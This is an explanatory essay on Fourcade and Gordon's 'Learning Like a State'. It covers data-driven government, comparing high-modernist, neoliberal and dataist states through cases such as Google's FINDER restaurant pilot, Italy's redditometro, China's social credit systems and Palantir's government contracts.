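# "Learning Like a State": Marion Fourcade and Jeffrey Gordon on government by data and algorithms

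## The article and the three kinds of state it compares

In 2020 the sociologist Marion Fourcade, of the University of California, Berkeley, and the legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon, then at Yale, published *Learning Like a State* in the first issue of the *Journal of Law and Political Economy*. The article is about government by data and algorithm, as when tax offices mine records for signs of cheating, courts use risk scores, and welfare agencies use software that flags claimants for investigation. Fourcade and Gordon ask how the state's structure, operations and politics change once officials come to depend on such systems, whereas critics often ask whether the systems are accurate or fair.

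The question came out of a debate among scholars of law and political economy, who study how law creates and protects economic power. One of them, Amy Kapczynski, had asked how to build public power strong enough to govern the large technology platforms. In a blog post that shares the article's title, Fourcade and Gordon reply that the ideology, technology and law behind the platforms have already distorted public power too, so anyone who wants the government to restrain the platforms should first examine how the government itself has changed.

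Fourcade and Gordon use "statecraft" to mean the way a state learns about society and intervenes in it. They argue that both the learning and the intervening are changing, and they show this by comparing the emerging kind of state with two older kinds, which they take from other scholars.

### Legibility and the high-modernist state

The article's title echoes *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the anthropologist James C. Scott. The book's central idea is legibility, which means that officials with no local knowledge can count, classify and read what they govern. Scott's short introduction to the idea, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), begins with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work for locals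 but would be useless to an ambulance dispatcher, so on state maps the road is Route 77. Permanent surnames made people identifiable to officials in the same way. When Florence attempted a census in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. These differences roughly matched how far the administration reached.

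Officials who make things legible also tend to change them. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters who valued woodland only for its timber then planted forests that were easier to count, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. For nearly a century, these forests provided a steady supply of cheap timber. Then the trees exhausted the soil that the old forest had built up, and growth fell steeply.

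In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott defines high modernism as a faith that borrows the authority of science and holds that experts can redesign society along rational lines. He argues that a full-scale disaster needs four things at once: a society that officials have made legible, this faith, an authoritarian state prepared to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. Fourcade and Gordon condense this account into the high-modernist state, which had great ambitions but little capacity to process information, and so forced its subjects into blunt categories. Their version leaves out that Scott regards simplification as an everyday tool on which citizenship and welfare also depend, and that he explains the disasters by politics as much as by defective knowledge.

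Brasília, the capital that Brazil began building on an empty site in the late 1950s, is the standard example. The planners gave housing, work, recreation and traffic each a separate space, and abolished the crowded street and the small square. Fourcade and Gordon interpret such layouts as a way to guarantee in advance that officials could measure the city. By 1980, Scott reports, 75 percent of the population lived in settlements that the plan had not anticipated, while the planned city held less than half of the 557,000 people projected for it. The squatters won land and services because they could organise and politicians wanted their votes.

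In the introduction to *Seeing Like a State*, Scott denies that his argument is a case for markets. He says large-scale capitalism flattens local variety just as the state does, except that for capitalists the simplification has to pay. The economist J. Bradford DeLong nevertheless placed the book at the end of the Austrian economists' long campaign against central planning in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999). Scott's point about capitalism also applies to digital government, because private firms design many of the categories that governments use.

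### The neoliberal state

The second kind of state comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who lectured on neoliberalism in 1978–79, and from the American political theorist Wendy Brown. Foucault called the study of how power shapes behaviour "governmentality". Lemke explains in *The birth of bio-politics* that government in this sense is "the conduct of conduct", ranging from governing oneself to governing others. Neoliberal government shapes people as economic agents. Foucault describes economic man as "an entrepreneur of himself", no longer merely a partner in exchange, in a passage Dilts quotes in *From 'Entrepreneur of the Self' to 'Care of the Self'*.

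Brown both follows and revises Foucault, as Hamburger (2018) notes in *Wendy Brown*, an interview with her. She calls neoliberalism a "political rationality" that treats the market as the model for all of society. In another interview, excerpted by e-flux, she says human beings become "market actors and nothing but". On this view, a student is an investor in future earnings and a school competes for students, whether or not any money changes hands.

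Fourcade and Gordon adopt the idea that each way of governing presupposes a particular subject. The neoliberal subject is *homo economicus*, and the state's task is to build markets and protect competition, which does not arise naturally. They also think this justification conceals a second agenda of transferring resources upward, in which poor and working-class people must compete for benefits while corporations and the wealthy are protected from competition. Their comparison is somewhat uneven because they judge the neoliberal state by whom it enriches and the high-modernist state mainly by how it knows society.

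### Dividuals and dataism

Fourcade and Gordon draw on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze to describe the people a data-driven state governs. His *Postscript on the Societies of Control* appeared in French in 1990 and in English in 1992. Foucault had described a society of enclosures, such as the school, the barracks, the factory and the prison. Deleuze argued that continuous, computerised control was replacing them. Enclosures identified a person by a signature and by a number that marked a place in the mass. Control uses codes that grant or refuse access, and it turns individuals into "dividuals", who can be divided into data. In an example Deleuze credits to Félix Guattari, residents of a city use an electronic card to pass each barrier. The card may not work on a given day or between certain hours, and the computer that tracks everyone's position matters more than the barrier.

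Fourcade and Gordon use "dividual" more narrowly than Deleuze did. Their dividuals are discrete slices of people and things, such as hospital visits, police stops and commuting trips. A health agency can act on hospital visits, and a police force on police stops, without forming a picture of the whole person.

"Dataism" comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who uses it for a belief system in which the universe consists of data flows and a thing's worth is what it contributes to data processing. The abstract of Harari's Cambridge lecture, *The Rise of Data Religion*, lists happiness, prosperity and even eternal life among the new faith's promises. In *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'*, a WorldPost interview on Noema's site, Harari described dataism as a shift in authority, in which people who once looked to God for guidance, and later to their own feelings, now ask Google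 or Facebook what to study or whom to marry.

Fourcade and Gordon apply this view of the universe to the state, making it a philosophy of governing. In this philosophy, society consists of data flows, the state's responsibility is to collect and process them, and a society is well governed when events match the state's models and predictions. This standard of good government is the furthest departure from Scott's planners. A high-modernist official would see a crowded, unlicensed street market as a failure of order, whereas a dataist official could be content with it if the state had predicted the crowd from sensor data.

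Fourcade and Gordon define dataism as an ideology that locates the purpose of government in what officials can measure rather than in the will of the people. A government can therefore use a great deal of data without being dataist. Fourcade and Gordon say that their view is close to the "machine learning state" of the legal scholars Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq, but that term refers to a state with the staff and technology to rely heavily on machine learning for surveillance, enforcement and security. Budgets and contracts can establish that a state has this capacity, but to establish that it is dataist, one would have to know how officials choose and justify their goals, which can't be determined from a list of the algorithms they use.

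### Machine learning and simpler automation

In a conventional program, a person writes the rule, such as flagging every tax return with deductions above half of income. In machine learning, engineers supply many past returns, with the fraudulent ones labelled, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings until its output matches the labels as closely as it can. The resulting program then scores new returns by a rule that nobody wrote. Other methods use no labels and group similar cases together, producing categories that no official had named beforehand.

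This is the technical basis for Fourcade and Gordon's claim that a state no longer has to simplify society to understand it. Brasília's planners fixed the categories first and built the city to fit them, whereas an algorithm can find regularities in how people already live. But people still decide which records go in and what the system should predict, and in their blog post Fourcade and Gordon reject the idea that bureaucrats simply follow the evidence.

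Machine learning also undermined the view that computers could not rival human experts. As late as 2005 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart defended that view, arguing that real experts act on tacit knowledge, which no set of rules can capture. But a system that learns from examples does not need explicit rules. In 2020 Fourcade and Gordon wrote that such systems outperformed human experts in many areas, including some narrow tasks in finance and medical imaging. They added in a footnote that the gains were sometimes marginal in predicting human behaviour. This is a problem for governments, which often want to make such predictions.

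The article also covers systems that do not learn. Another footnote extends the discussion to government automation in general, including traditional computing and statistics, and one of the cases is about errors in an ordinary spreadsheet. This wide scope suits the argument about accountability, because an official can use a spreadsheet to avoid responsibility as easily as a neural network. It is much less suited to the argument about emergent categories. A spreadsheet does not find new categories in data, so examples of that kind cannot support the claim that the state has a new way of knowing.

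### The three states side by side

The table below summarizes a comparison that Fourcade and Gordon make in prose. An asterisk marks the one cell inferred from their account.

| | High-modernist state | Neoliberal state | Dataist state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it governs** | Subjects and territory, in broad fixed categories | *Homo economicus*, the competing economic agent | Dividuals: slices of people and things |
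| **What it fears or seeks** | Fears disorder, especially in remote regions | Seeks economic growth and competition | Seeks readiness for threats and opportunities that may arise anywhere |
| **Main tool** | Borders, censuses and planned space | Statistics; the building and protection of markets | Machine learning on data of every kind |
| **Typical failure** | Overgeneralises and denies local differences | Exposes the poor to competition and shields the wealthy from it* | Misses collective causes and slow-building problems |

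The asterisk is there because Fourcade and Gordon present the unequal treatment of rich and poor as the neoliberal state's hidden purpose. Whether it is also a failure depends on which purpose one judges it by.

The three kinds of state overlap more than the table suggests. Fourcade and Gordon say that dataism builds on both of its predecessors, since it takes up the project of total measurement and pursues it in a neoliberal way, by allocating rights and benefits according to estimates of what each person deserves. The overlap is especially clear in the row for tools. Fourcade and Gordon call statistics the technique of choice of neoliberal government, but they also describe it as a science that states made for their own use long before neoliberalism, and a census is a form of statistics.

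The differences in the first row are more convincing. Neoliberal government tries to produce rational economic agents, while dataist government seeks the desired behaviour even if it comes from bias or emotion. Dataist government is hierarchical like the high-modernist state, since in both technocrats plan or nudge and citizens live with the result.

Actual governments can mix the types. China's social credit systems, one of the article's examples, use large amounts of data to measure people against a fixed ideal of trustworthiness, so they pursue a high-modernist aim by dataist means. In a later essay, Farrell and Fourcade describe "high-tech modernism", in which algorithms classify as a bureaucracy does and also allocate and self-adjust as a market does. Such cases seem better described as hybrids than as a separate third type of state.

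Fourcade and Gordon only begin to explain why the dataist state has appeared now. They suggest that Western states, after decades of anti-government ideology and shrinking capacity, have settled for managing social problems as they turn into crises. In the global South, they suggest, multinational firms brought in digital administration before states had the capacity to take on the work themselves. This is plausible, but they do not test it against countries where the state stayed strong.

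The article is a theoretical synthesis, with no new interviews, archives or data. Its cases come from newspaper reports and other people's research, such as Virginia Eubanks's on automated welfare and Fleur Johns's on a data laboratory in Jakarta. Cases chosen to illustrate a pattern can show that the pattern exists and how its parts might fit together, but not how common it is or whether features found in Italy, Singapore and the United States belong to a single kind of state. Fourcade and Gordon say outright that one central question, whether mixing public and private power strengthens or weakens the state, is empirical.

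Fourcade and Gordon propose an alternative, a state that learns to "see like a citizen" by letting the people whom a problem affects help decide what to measure. They argue that an alternative is needed for three reasons. First, the dataist state may be less accountable than its predecessors, despite its promise of greater transparency. Second, as the state collects more data, it increasingly chooses policies based on what the data make possible. Third, corporations are remaking the state by profiting from data that only it could create and by competing with it to perform public functions.

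## How a state that learns from data sees and acts

Fourcade and Gordon's claim that available data increasingly determine policy depends on how officials get from records to action. They never set this out as a procedure, but their account amounts to a cycle. An agency gathers data without a fixed purpose. An algorithm finds patterns in the data, and these become the categories through which officials see the population. The categories suggest where, or on whom, to act. The agency acts, and the results go back into the database.

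The state collects data first, partly because most organisations now treat collection as normal and partly because watching everyone is easier than watching a carefully chosen few. Analysts then look for whatever relationships hold up in the data, an approach Fourcade and Gordon call "agnostic", and learn what and whom they can reliably predict. In this inductive statecraft, the state sets only broad goals and lets exploratory analysis supply the more immediate ones. A health ministry might start with the goal of public health and end up acting on fitness-tracker readings or searches for certain symptoms.

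The cycle can go wrong when the data measure something other than the goal. Fourcade and Gordon cite three kinds of prediction in the United States that used health costs to measure health needs, police activity to measure crime, and officials' decisions to measure harm to children. Feedback can make such an error worse, because a city that sends more police to a district will usually record more crime there.

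Data could let planners adapt a city after people start living in it. The planners of Brasília, and of Chandigarh in India, built streets wide enough for the heaviest traffic they expected. For Toronto's waterfront, Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, proposed an automated system that would use sensor data to give streets over to bicycles, pedestrians or priority vehicles as needed. Apps would deliver food, sanitation and work space on demand. Because the plan would have followed how people lived, Fourcade and Gordon think Scott's critique of rigid planning would not have applied. But the company abandoned the scheme, so we know what it hoped to do but not how the streets would have worked. Even in the proposed system, somebody had to decide what the sensors would record and which vehicles deserved priority.

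### Behaviour, the near future and ranking

Fourcade and Gordon conclude that a state that governs this way manages behaviour, looks only a short way ahead, and ranks people.

A state that learns from data manages behaviour because its data mostly record what individuals do, which leads officials to look for individual causes. Fourcade and Gordon's model for this is the "nudge" of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which means arranging a choice so that people tend to take the option the designer thinks best. They also quote the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who argues that governments have given up governing causes, which is difficult and expensive, and govern effects instead. For example, an agency might send help to the people most likely to go bankrupt over medical bills without lowering the bills. To find those people, it would have to watch the whole population, because anyone could be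 at risk. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov makes a similar point about terrorism. He says intelligence services now treat it as a problem of finding suspects rather than a matter of history and foreign policy.

People who work with individual records do seem tempted to look for individual causes, but they don't have to. Epidemiologists use such records to show that an illness clusters around a workplace or a water supply. The more important pressure is probably cost, since, as Agamben points out, causes are more expensive to fix than effects.

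The short horizon comes from the limits of prediction. Threats that build up over decades, such as climate change, and rare catastrophes, such as financial crises, are hard to predict, so the state regulates by "leading indicators", measures that should move before the threat arrives. These cannot establish that the danger has passed, but officials may settle for them because they are at least predictable. Short-lived predictions also lead officials to act at once. The state can plan if a database flags the same terrorist suspects for years, but it only has time to react if the list keeps changing. Fleur Johns similarly found that staff at Pulse Lab Jakarta, a data laboratory, imagined a future about as long as their current project. But governments also use climate projections that run to the end of the century, so the short horizon applies to predictions from recent behaviour, not to data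 in general.

The more finely a state can distinguish between people, the more it can rank them and treat them differently. Fourcade and Gordon expect it to do this mainly through means-testing, which reserves benefits for those who qualify by income or need. The same distinctions can serve political control. One of Fourcade and Gordon's examples is Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which the government linked to welfare benefits, then extended to more and more purposes and made increasingly compulsory. Aadhaar shows how much can come to depend on a single record, but it is weaker evidence that categories now emerge from patterns in data, because its basic function is to identify people.

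### Choosing restaurants from Google searches

The article's best-documented case of inductive statecraft is a pilot in which Google helped two American cities choose restaurants to inspect. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018), by researchers from Google, Harvard and the cities' own agencies, describes the system, called FINDER. One model estimated whether a search was about food poisoning, after learning from searches that led people to spend a long time on web pages about the subject. A second model used the location histories of people who had agreed to share them to identify which restaurants the searchers had visited in the previous three days. FINDER then calculated the proportion of each restaurant's visitors who had later searched for signs of food poisoning.

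Each morning, the health departments of Las Vegas (from May to August 2016) and Chicago (from November 2016 to March 2017) received a list of restaurants that FINDER had flagged as possibly unsafe. They sent inspectors who did not know whether FINDER or the usual procedure had prompted the visit. A restaurant counted as unsafe if its grade reflected a serious violation of the health code.

| Reason for inspection | Inspections | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
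|---|---|---|---|
| **FINDER, both cities** | 132 | 69 | 52.3% |
| **All other inspections, both cities** | 10,786 | 2,662 | 24.7% |
| **Routine inspections, both cities** | 9,495 | 2,154 | 22.7% |
| **FINDER, Chicago only** | 71 | 37 | 52.1% |
| **Complaints, Chicago only** | 1,291 | 508 | 39.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 3.1 times, but that figure compares odds (unsafe restaurants divided by safe ones) after adjusting for city and type of restaurant. The share of unsafe restaurants was about 2.1 times as high, which is still a large gain, and the blind inspections make it credible. FINDER also did better than complaints, though by a smaller margin. One likely reason for this advantage is that people tend to blame the last place they ate, while FINDER traced 38 percent of the illnesses to a restaurant visited earlier.

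The results also give some support to the idea that data can correct official categories. The cities already classed restaurants as high, medium or low risk according to how they prepared food. Inspectors found four of the nine low-risk restaurants that FINDER flagged to be unsafe, compared with 7.9 percent of other low-risk restaurants, though nine is a very small sample.

Fourcade and Gordon object that FINDER can detect a bad kitchen only after some customers have eaten there, become ill and searched for their symptoms, whereas rules on food handling apply before anyone is ill. It also covered only Google users who shared their location, and it missed some restaurants that complaints had identified. Sadilek and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to ordinary inspection, partly for scheduling visits that the law already requires.

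The pilot fits the theory less neatly than Fourcade and Gordon suggest. It led inspectors to the kitchen, where the cause was, rather than nudging diners or treating their behaviour as the problem. The goal came from people, who had written the health code that defined an unsafe restaurant, and not from the data. Sadilek and colleagues suggest that inspection results could later help retrain the model, but this feedback was only a plan. The pilot does show the middle of the cycle, in which a pattern nobody had specified determines the next target.

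### Who stays invisible to Italy's income meter

A state that acts on recorded behaviour will miss people whose wrongdoing leaves no trace in its records. Fourcade and Gordon borrow Morozov's example of the Italian *redditometro*, or "income meter", which tax officials use to compare what people spend with the income they declare. It can expose a trader who takes cash and lives well on a small declared income, but it is useless against a billionaire with offshore trusts, whose spending is unlikely to exceed their declared income. Morozov concludes that such tools suit a policy of austerity and leave the people responsible for the fiscal crisis untouched.

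The redditometro is a flawed example of inductive statecraft because no algorithm discovered the indicators it uses. De Marco (2025), in *Il nuovo accertamento sintetico*, traces the tool to a ministerial decree of 1992. Officials estimate income from indicators listed in a decree, including domestic staff, horses, pay-television subscriptions and online games, and adjust for household type and region. The tool looks more like an old-fashioned official form that databases now help to fill in.

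Politics shaped its later history more than data did. A 2018 law repealed the decree then in force and required the government to consult the national statistics institute and consumer groups before issuing another, as Finanza & Fisco reported. The new decree came on 7 May 2024. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), the finance ministry put it on hold sixteen days later, until parliament's rules for such assessments had changed.

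Since the change that August, officials may assess someone in this way only if the income they estimate is at least a fifth higher than the declared income and more than ten times the annual social allowance, or roughly €70,000. In an example De Marco quotes, a taxpayer who declares €30,000 but whose spending implies an income of €39,000 could not be assessed. De Marco thinks this treats taxpayers unequally, since a person below the threshold may hide a much larger share of income than a person above it. De Marco also warns that people may arrange their affairs to stay below the threshold.

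So the reform protected many of the small evaders whom Morozov expected the tool to catch, and the tool still doesn't flag the billionaire's spending. Lawmakers created the first blind spot deliberately, and only the second is due to the data.

The redditometro now brings in very little. In 2025 the state contested more than €35 million and collected about 1 percent of it, according to Money.it's *Il Redditometro va in soffitta e non fa più paura*. Zazoom's *Lotta all'evasione addio al redditometro* (2026), a repost from the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, puts the amount collected at about €400,000 in a year. It adds that parties in both government and opposition dislike the tool because it costs them support. Informazione Fiscale's *Redditometro* (2026) still described it in July as one of the tax agency's instruments.

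### Social credit and Xinjiang

China's social credit systems start from a fixed ideal of trustworthiness rather than from patterns in the data. They measure people and companies by whether they obey laws, pay court judgments and honour contracts. Fourcade and Gordon acknowledge that the systems are "anything but 'agnostic'", yet use them as an example of the dataist state.

It is hard to see how one label covers both social credit and the restaurant pilot. A blacklist of people who ignore court judgments needs a rule and court records, but it doesn't need machine learning or a new category to emerge. Social credit does share with the other cases the scale of data collection and the practice of attaching consequences to a person's record. Government bodies have asked social media companies to build blacklists into their platforms. A user's contacts there may see the listing, and it may block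 anything from in-app purchases to government contracts.

Fourcade and Gordon call the project's scope "totalizing", which also fits the announced plan better than the details they give. They describe separate efforts by different arms of the central state, some city governments and commercial companies. This differs from the popular image of one national score for every citizen. They leave open how far the various records work together.

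Xinjiang, the western region where many Uighurs live, is a much darker case than credit scoring and should be considered separately. Fourcade and Gordon cite a *New York Times* report from May 2019 that the authorities were collecting blood, fingerprints, voice recordings, iris scans and photographs from minority groups, while generally ignoring the Han Chinese, who made up 36 percent of the region's population. In many systems bias gets into the data by accident or from past practice, but here officials introduced it by choosing whom to record. Fourcade and Gordon fear that machine learning will apply the same division automatically and on a larger scale, with no democratic scrutiny to correct it. That danger exists whether or not the state is dataist, because the division is based on ethnicity, the kind of broad label that high-modernist officials used.

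### Whether the state still has to flatten society

These cases bear on the boldest claim in this part of the article, that the state no longer needs "to flatten society to make it legible". It is plausible that the state no longer needs to standardize streets and surnames. But the claim goes too far if it also covers what the state knows about society, because a statistical model is itself a simplification.

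A model that learns by matching its examples as closely as possible overall gains most from getting common cases right and loses little by getting rare ones wrong. It tends to do worse for small groups, for people who seldom appear in the records and for anything new, and it may give no warning when a case is unlike the examples it learned from. A caseworker who meets a strange case can stop and ask what the rule was for, but a program applies the boundary it has learned between categories, sometimes with great confidence. Authoritarian governments also lose much of the behaviour from which a model could learn to predict unrest, because they punish open dissent.

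FINDER shows how a model can take in a great deal of data and still discard most of it. Its search classifier could use up to 50,000 features, far more than any inspector's form, but the system's final output for each restaurant was a single proportion. A café with a dirty kitchen would give no signal if its customers didn't share their location with Google.

Farrell and Fourcade (2023) make a more cautious claim in a later paper, *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, where they write that machine learning does not strip away "nearly as much information" as high modernism did. Their example is Netflix, which sorts viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities" and moves them as their choices change. This difference of degree is compatible with the objection about rare cases, because categories can become much finer for most people and still serve unusual people badly.

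Finer categories also make it harder for people to challenge how they are classified. Under redlining, American lenders marked off poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods, and anyone who looked at the map could see it. Individual credit scores made lending decisions harder to contest, and some lenders now use signals as weak as a phone's average battery level. People who have low scores for such a reason cannot easily find one another. Farrell and Fourcade argue that people used to know their category and could embrace or fight it, but that closed feedback loops increasingly reclassify them without their knowledge.

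Fourcade and Gordon come close to the same objection in their conclusion. If officials mine new data for solutions to goals that technocrats impose, they write, the result may be "another high-modernist disaster". They also endorse Ben Green's warning that a city run as a series of optimisation problems could be as unlivable as a high-modernist one. This is hard to reconcile with their view that Scott's critique would not have applied to Toronto. The two positions are consistent only if one distinguishes the city from the model of it. A digital state can leave the streets as they are and simplify the city in its models, but once it acts on those models people may adapt, as Italian taxpayers might by keeping their spending below the threshold.

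Whether that ends in disaster depends on more than the quality of the model. In Scott's account, disaster also required a state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist it. Italian politicians cut back the redditometro because they were losing support over it. The minorities in Xinjiang whose blood and iris scans the authorities collect have no comparable power over the officials who govern them.

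## How public data and public functions pass to private firms

Governments far milder than Xinjiang's also compel people to supply data when they require them to file a tax return, show a passport or send a child to school. Each requirement creates a record that would not otherwise exist. Fourcade and Gordon call this "data minting", by analogy with a state issuing currency, and use the idea to explain what private firms gain from working with governments.

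### How the state mints data

Minting starts when the state obliges people to provide information. A resident has to declare income, for example, and the tax office decides what counts as income and files the declaration under the resident's number. Police stops, border checks and censuses create records in much the same way. In their blog post, Fourcade and Gordon add schools to this list and say that the state records children, prisoners, foreigners and the poor most closely. Agencies also ask for data that they cannot easily compel people to provide, and present sharing it as good citizenship.

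Fourcade and Gordon compare data with money and adopt a disputed theory of money, in which a government with its own currency must spend or lend money into the economy before anyone can pay tax with it. On this theory, taxes keep up demand for the currency, restrain inflation and redistribute wealth. The more common view is that citizens have money first and the state then takes some of it in tax. Fourcade and Gordon argue that data, like money, are not simply sitting in private hands for the state to collect. The parallel extends to business, since banks create credit that state money ultimately backs, and many American data brokers began by digitising paper records from courthouses, vehicle departments and tax assessors, sometimes selling them back to the government.

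Fourcade and Gordon also explain how collecting data differs from collecting taxes. The state cannot create data at will, as it can print money, because somebody has to cross the border or fill in the form. A given kind of data is useful only if many people produce it. Everyone agrees that the money taxpayers hand over was theirs, whereas companies and governments treat personal information as free for the taking. The legal scholar Julie Cohen traces this attitude to the 1994 invention of the cookie, which lets a website recognise its visitors and which people increasingly had to accept to do business online. Finally, taxes often fall most heavily on the rich, but the poor may have to disclose the most data, since officials are quicker to suspect them of crime or of cheating on benefits.

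The point about bulk is true of prediction but not of every use, because a single tax return is valuable to an auditor investigating that taxpayer. A more important difference for the question of private gain is that a school can give its records to a company and still keep them, whereas someone who spends a coin no longer has it. The public can therefore lose control of its data, and any share in the profits, without noticing.

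### From school records to paid services

Educational software shows how public data can pass to private firms. A company gives its product to a few enthusiastic teachers, hoping they will persuade their administrators to buy the paid version. School staff then upload grades, attendance records, test scores and demographic information, which the school has largely because children must attend. The program also tracks what pupils and teachers do in it, which gives the company data the school never had. The company can use both sets of data to sell premium services to schools and families, or to target advertising.

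Parents can turn down the premium service, but their children may have no choice about using the software. The case is therefore a good example of a legal duty producing a commercial asset, but it is a composite. Fourcade and Gordon name Khan Academy and Naviance as products of this general type without showing that either went through every step, and Khan Academy is a non-profit organisation.

### Who owns the results

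A data sharing agreement is the contract that governs such a transfer. It specifies which data the parties share, what each party may do with them and at what cost. The state may be one of the parties, but it also enforces the privacy laws that limit the agreement, and its courts settle disputes over what the agreement means.

For Fourcade and Gordon, the central question is who can claim ownership of the raw data, the intermediate analyses and the final products. A school district might own its attendance records, for example, while a vendor owns the scores that estimate each pupil's risk of dropping out. The vendor might also keep a model it improved by calculating those scores. Fourcade and Gordon do not propose a general answer, and actual agreements settle the question in different ways.

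Fourcade and Gordon cite a 2019 agreement that let Amazon use material from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to answer health questions on its Alexa devices. *Public Actors Without Public Values* (Taylor 2021) explains that Amazon could build new products from the material and share it with third parties, while the NHS would receive nothing. The health department withheld parts of the contract, saying that publishing them might harm Amazon's commercial interests. *Corporate Capture* (Baykurt 2024) reports that officials told critics the deal involved no patient data and the information was already online. If they were right, the NHS gave away commercially valuable medical information that it had compiled, but not records generated from its patients.

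The map the United States uses to distribute federal broadband money fits the theory more closely. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission hired CostQuest, a private company, to overhaul it. Public bodies contributed to the underlying database, yet Baykurt reports that the finished map is proprietary and that even public institutions must pay a licence fee to use it.

### When the state has competitors

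Fourcade and Gordon acknowledge that people have long worried that outsourcing weakens public control. Their "more novel claim" is that when the state describes its purpose as providing statistics, open data or digital services, it invites comparison with any company that offers the same thing. The state may well lose that comparison, partly because such companies are usually better at digital services, and partly because it has to treat citizens equally, while a company can rank its customers and charge them different prices.

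Under an ordinary outsourcing contract, the government remains the authority that buys the service. A firm that competes with the government can go further and persuade people that they don't need the public version. Fourcade and Gordon mention QuantCube, which estimates economic growth from social media, search queries and satellite images, work that official statisticians used to do. They also discuss Facebook's plan for a global currency, the Libra. But states, unlike ordinary businesses, can regulate or forbid their competitors. France's finance minister warned that countries' monetary sovereignty was at stake, as Taylor recounts, and Facebook never launched the Libra.

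The argument about equal treatment is also less damaging to the state than it seems. A company that can avoid expensive customers will look efficient partly because it serves the easy ones. Its advantage matters most to people who judge government by speed and convenience. People who expect to be expensive to serve have a good reason to prefer a provider that must accept them.

Private rivals can also win because officials remove the public service, whether or not the rivals do the job better. In *The Right Understands That All Governance Is Data Governance*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen describes how the second Trump administration cut federal data collection on the climate, drug use and maternal mortality. She argues that such cuts clear the way for commercial substitutes, which some on the right have long wanted for the National Weather Service.

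### Palantir's contracts

Palantir, an American company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, sells software that combines an organisation's separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them. Fourcade and Gordon cite Palantir's 2018 contract to help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) find tax cheats. The agency had lost hundreds of special agents to budget cuts, while its data had grown tenfold in a decade. Fourcade and Gordon worry about what the company would do with the data and whether government transparency laws would apply.

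Palantir's government work has since grown substantially. Marcus writes in *Has Big Brother arrived?* that the Trump administration reportedly spent more than $113 million with the company in the early months of Trump's second term. Palantir was building tools to track migrants' movements in real time and to streamline tax data. Smith (2026) reported in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* that by July 2026 the Small Business Administration had expanded its use of Palantir's software against pandemic loan fraud, in a crackdown that had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers.

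Palantir received some of this work without competition. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, described a memo that ordered agencies to find uses for the company's software but did not address the justifications that no-bid awards require. In October, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) cancelled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million and moved its system for tracking visa screening onto Palantir's platform. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, reported that the published justification gave no price, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir.

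Palantir tells its critics that it is "a data processor, not a data controller", and that its clients decide what happens to their data. If so, it differs from the school software vendor, because it earns its money from software, not from the records. But a company can become hard to replace without owning an agency's data. Transparency also remains a concern, and in 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight sued for records of how the administration uses Palantir's tools.

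Palantir's £330 million contract with the NHS shows what leaving a supplier involves. *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* (Constantin, 2026) reported that British MPs had called the reliance on Palantir a weakness. The contract allowed the government to leave at the end of its initial term in early 2027, according to *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). In November 2026 ministers chose to continue until March 2029, although the deal could have run until 2031, according to *Deep Dive* (The Bear, 2026). *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will begin looking for a replacement in late 2027.

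Campaigners disagreed about how much they had won. Good Law Project celebrated the contract's 2029 end date in *WIN* (2026) and quoted the health minister, James Frith, on the need to end "over-dependence" on one supplier. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objected that ministers had extended the contract for two years when they could have ended it immediately.

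The British government kept the legal power to leave. That puts it in a better position than South Africa, where a company that distributed welfare payments used the data it gathered to market other products to the recipients. Taylor recounts that a court found the company had engaged in corrupt practices, but the company kept the contract because the government could not pay people without it. The NHS faces a less extreme version of this problem. Even if it owned its patients' records, someone would have to build or buy a replacement for Palantir's software before the hospitals could switch.

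Palantir's case therefore fits the old complaint about outsourcing better than the new claim about competition. The company does not offer patients another health service or taxpayers another tax office. The British government hopes to replace Palantir with British technology firms and does not plan to bring the work back into the public sector.

### The order on information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, an executive order that made it official policy to connect the American government's databases. A silo is a store of data that other agencies cannot reach. The order requires agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems, so that they can look for waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had thirty days to cancel or change guidance that hindered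 data sharing. They must also secure "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, even when a third party holds the data.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* justifies this by citing an estimated $236 billion in improper payments in the 2023 fiscal year, a figure that includes poor record-keeping as well as fraud. The order applies only as far as existing law allows. Viljoen recalls that a 1965 proposal for a National Data Bank caused a backlash that eventually led Congress to pass the Privacy Act of 1974. The act restricts what agencies can disclose to one another, and other statutes protect tax and school records. In *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Venzke (2025) stresses that a president cannot override these laws by executive order. Venzke also warns that matching records is difficult. In 2024,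 a tool that passed tax data to the Department of Education gave the wrong income for about 15 percent of student aid applications.

Legal limits depend on officials who are willing to apply them. Turton, Bing and Asher-Schapiro (2025), in *The IRS Is Building a Vast System*, reported that by July 2025 IRS engineers were finishing a system to send tax records to the Department of Homeland Security automatically. The agency's top lawyer, Andrew De Mello, refused a request for more than seven million home addresses because it did not comply with the law, and he was out of the job two days later.

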